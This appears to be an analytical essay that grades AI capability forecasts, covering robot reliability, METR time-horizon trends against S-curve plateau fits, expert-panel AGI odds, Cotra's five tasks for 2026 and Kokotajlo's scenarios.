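Forecasts of AI limits have so far held up best for physical work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, a Google DeepMind system, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This is better evidence than a promotional video, but Frey and Osborne made an exception for structured settings like production lines.

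The success rate is less impressive for longer jobs. If clearing a kitchen takes 20 actions at 96% each, and the robot can't repair its mistakes, it finishes without a mistake 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, it finishes with none left unrepaired 92% of the time. A dropped cup is harder to repair than a line of code, so a home robot would need to make far fewer mistakes or get much better at repairing them.

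Homes also vary more than factories do. A robot can practise for millions of steps and still meet something new when the light changes or an object is lighter than expected, according to NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026). Ying Wang and colleagues at New York University developed a way for a robot's world model, the part that predicts the results of its actions, to adjust to such surprises during planning. This addresses a likely cause of the failure. If their method or a similar one works in ordinary homes, the limit will have applied only to robots that stop learning when their training ends.

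"General dexterity" needs a definition before anyone can grade it. One version might be "No robot on sale by the end of 2028 will load the dishwasher, fold a basket of laundry and take out the rubbish in 20 homes it has never seen, without remote help, succeeding at least 90% of the time." A robot that sorts car parts doesn't disprove that claim, and of the three limits discussed here, this one is the most likely to hold for a few more years. Douglas also predicted that robotics would start working "much, much faster than people expect", but nobody can grade that without first defining what people expect.

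### Are the capability curves about to flatten?

METR's time horizons have roughly doubled every seven months since 2019. METR gets that figure by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which assumes a constant doubling time. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the same data fit a coming plateau about as well. They took 15 leading models and fitted an S-shaped curve,

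*h* = *γ* / (1 + e^(−(*ad* + *b*))),

where *h* is the horizon, *d* the release date, *γ* the ceiling, and *a* and *b* set the curve's slope and position. The fitted curve was steepest on 6 June 2025. A curve of this shape is at half its ceiling at that point, so the fit implied that horizons would never get much beyond twice their level of mid-2025.

They also proposed a model in which the base model's ability follows one S-curve, the boost from training in reasoning follows another, and the two are multiplied together. In their fit, the base curve began to bend in November 2024 and the reasoning curve was due to bend on 6 June 2026. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one bends, and then levels off. On this account, the steady growth of recent years came from a series of inventions, each of which took over as the gains from the previous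 one ran out.

By their measure, the simple S-curve fits far better than METR's line, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. They concede that the comparison isn't fair, because METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons and they fitted the horizons themselves. When the horizons are fitted directly, missing a 160-minute horizon by a tenth adds 256 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a 4-minute horizon by half adds only 4, so a few models from 2025 largely determine the shape of the curve. They also checked the fit only against the data they had used to make it.

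Newer models soon exceeded the simple curve. METR had measured 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 by mid-January, but the 15 models didn't include it. Opus 4.6 followed in February at about 12 hours, as Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. That estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. But Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander gave the paper first place in a hall of fame for people who declare too early that a trend is bending.

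He is right about the simple curve, but the two-part model needs a separate grade. Its projection stayed close to METR's trend until about 3 July 2026 and flattened only after that, so a model released in February can't refute the plateau. Most of the later evidence doesn't measure time horizons, but it doesn't suggest that progress is levelling off either. Systems had reached about 94% on FrontierMath by September, and the proofs on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis followed.

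Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared how well different curves predict data not used to fit them, a check that Ge and colleagues lacked. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. This is evidence against an early plateau, but it fits Ge and colleagues' account of where the recent growth came from.

The real disagreement is over whether another invention as large as reasoning will arrive. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a plateau unless one arrives, and they leave that question to others. The theorem can't settle it either, because it assumes a fixed number of S-curves. *Position*, the version of their paper for the ICML conference, also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

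Alexander suggests that anyone who distrusts all the detailed models fall back on Lindy's Law, the rule of expecting a trend of unknown cause to last about as long again as it already has. In his version, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a chance of *s*/(*T* + *s*) of ending within the next *s* years. He counts seven years of rapid progress since 2019, which gives a 22% chance that it ends within two more. But the result depends heavily on the starting date. Someone who dates the present trend from the first reasoning model, in September 2024, would now put that chance at 47%.

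A claim about flattening also has to name the tasks and the success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the time horizon will be years or even decades at 50% reliability but only hours or days at 90%. The horizon could flatten at one success rate while it kept rising at the other. A developer of the time-horizon measure, writing for METR (2026), adds that the measure does not show how long an AI can work on its own, and that many people overstate its precision.

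### What the expert panel expects by 2040

The LEAP panel's answers from April and May 2026 also imply a slowdown. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of the year and gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. That increase is 1.2 doublings, which would take until about September 2027 at seven months per doubling. If it took until mid-2030, each doubling would take nearly three years. The superforecasters' date for eight hours was 2028, which fits the recent trend much better.

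The survey also asked what would enable or block artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results gives dates without ranking the obstacles, but the dates show how much weight the experts gave to obstacles in total. The survey defined AGI as a system on public sale that does two things:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
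- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives 20%, so a typical expert thinks something will probably prevent AGI, or prevent agreement about it, until 2040. That could be a missing ability, a high price, a ban on sale or a minority of occupations that remain hard to automate. The experts also differ widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The median forecast is therefore weak support for any particular bottleneck.

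### Five tasks with a deadline of 31 December 2026

Cotra published a more concrete set of limits in January 2026, in a Planned Obsolescence post cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum. She named five tasks and was about 80% sure, for each one, that AI still wouldn't be able to do it at the end of the year.

| Task | Provisional grade in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Win at the card game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player, with a general-purpose setup and no prior training on guides | Open. Fable 5.2's knowledge runs to June 2026 and may include guides, in which case her rules call for a newer game |
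| Organise a typical wedding for 100 guests, including the venue, suppliers and seating | Open. It needs a trial with real suppliers and a real budget |
| Make a film of over ten minutes, from a one-paragraph prompt, that she can't easily tell from a festival short | Open. It depends on her eye |
| Make a text game with at least ten hours of play, as good as a named classic, or a visual novel clearly better than another named game | Open. It also depends on her judgement |
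| Write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science outlet could publish | Failed |

Several results have proved the mathematics item wrong, and OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem would meet the standard by itself. A strict grader could say that the AI didn't start from scratch because people chose the problem. The forecast would then be correct as worded, but its main point would still be largely wrong.

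The evidence for the wedding is only indirect. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. That suggests it could use booking sites, but the test doesn't involve negotiating with a florist over months.

If the other four limits hold through 31 December, her average Brier score will be (4 × 0.04 + 0.64)/5 = 0.16. Someone whose 80% forecasts come true exactly 80% of the time also averages 0.16. She told readers to expect one failure in five, so this one wouldn't count against her. But five forecasts are too few to prove that she is well calibrated, and she will judge two or three of them herself.

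The list is still a good model for other forecasters because it has a date, a probability and named standards of comparison. Cotra also paired each task with an easier one of the same kind that she expected AI to manage, such as a birthday party for about 20 children or a four-minute film, which shows readers where she thought the boundary lay.

### Trends do end

These failures don't show that the next limit forecast will fail too, because some trends do level off. Alexander's own post includes the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for anything faster. Processor clock speeds stopped rising for physical reasons. His hall of fame, which also includes United Nations projections of birth rates and official forecasts of solar power, contains only people who predicted too early that a trend would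 level off. Nobody has collected the forecasters who got the timing right, so the hall of fame can't show how common they are.

Past failures give a new claim a low starting probability, which evidence for that claim can raise. Suppose 30% of such claims hold for five years, and a new one has survived better prompts, tools and larger models. If a claim that will hold is four times as likely to survive those tests as one that won't, its chance of holding rises to 0.3 × 4/(0.3 × 4 + 0.7), or 63%. The reversal curse came to be accepted as a durable limit in roughly this way, and it would have been a mistake to dismiss it because other sceptics had been wrong about other things.

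Skill at predicting capabilities may also not carry over to other subjects. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning about $17 billion a year combined, little more than half the real figure. The survey's outdated starting point explains part of this error.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves, agents, and the approximate size of 2024's largest training run. He also expected the internet to break up into ideological blocs, which didn't happen. In *AI 2027*, China centralises its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can extend trend lines for technical progress,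 but no trend line shows whether the United States and China will negotiate. Two scenarios that share an author are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible.

One of Nardo's examples shows that an AI ability can arrive without the effects a forecaster expected. Kokotajlo says he was "probably just wrong" to expect AI persuasion to shift people's political views. AI has since out-persuaded debating champions in experiments, so the ability arrived. He overestimated how much it would change politics by now, an error he could not have found using a persuasion benchmark.
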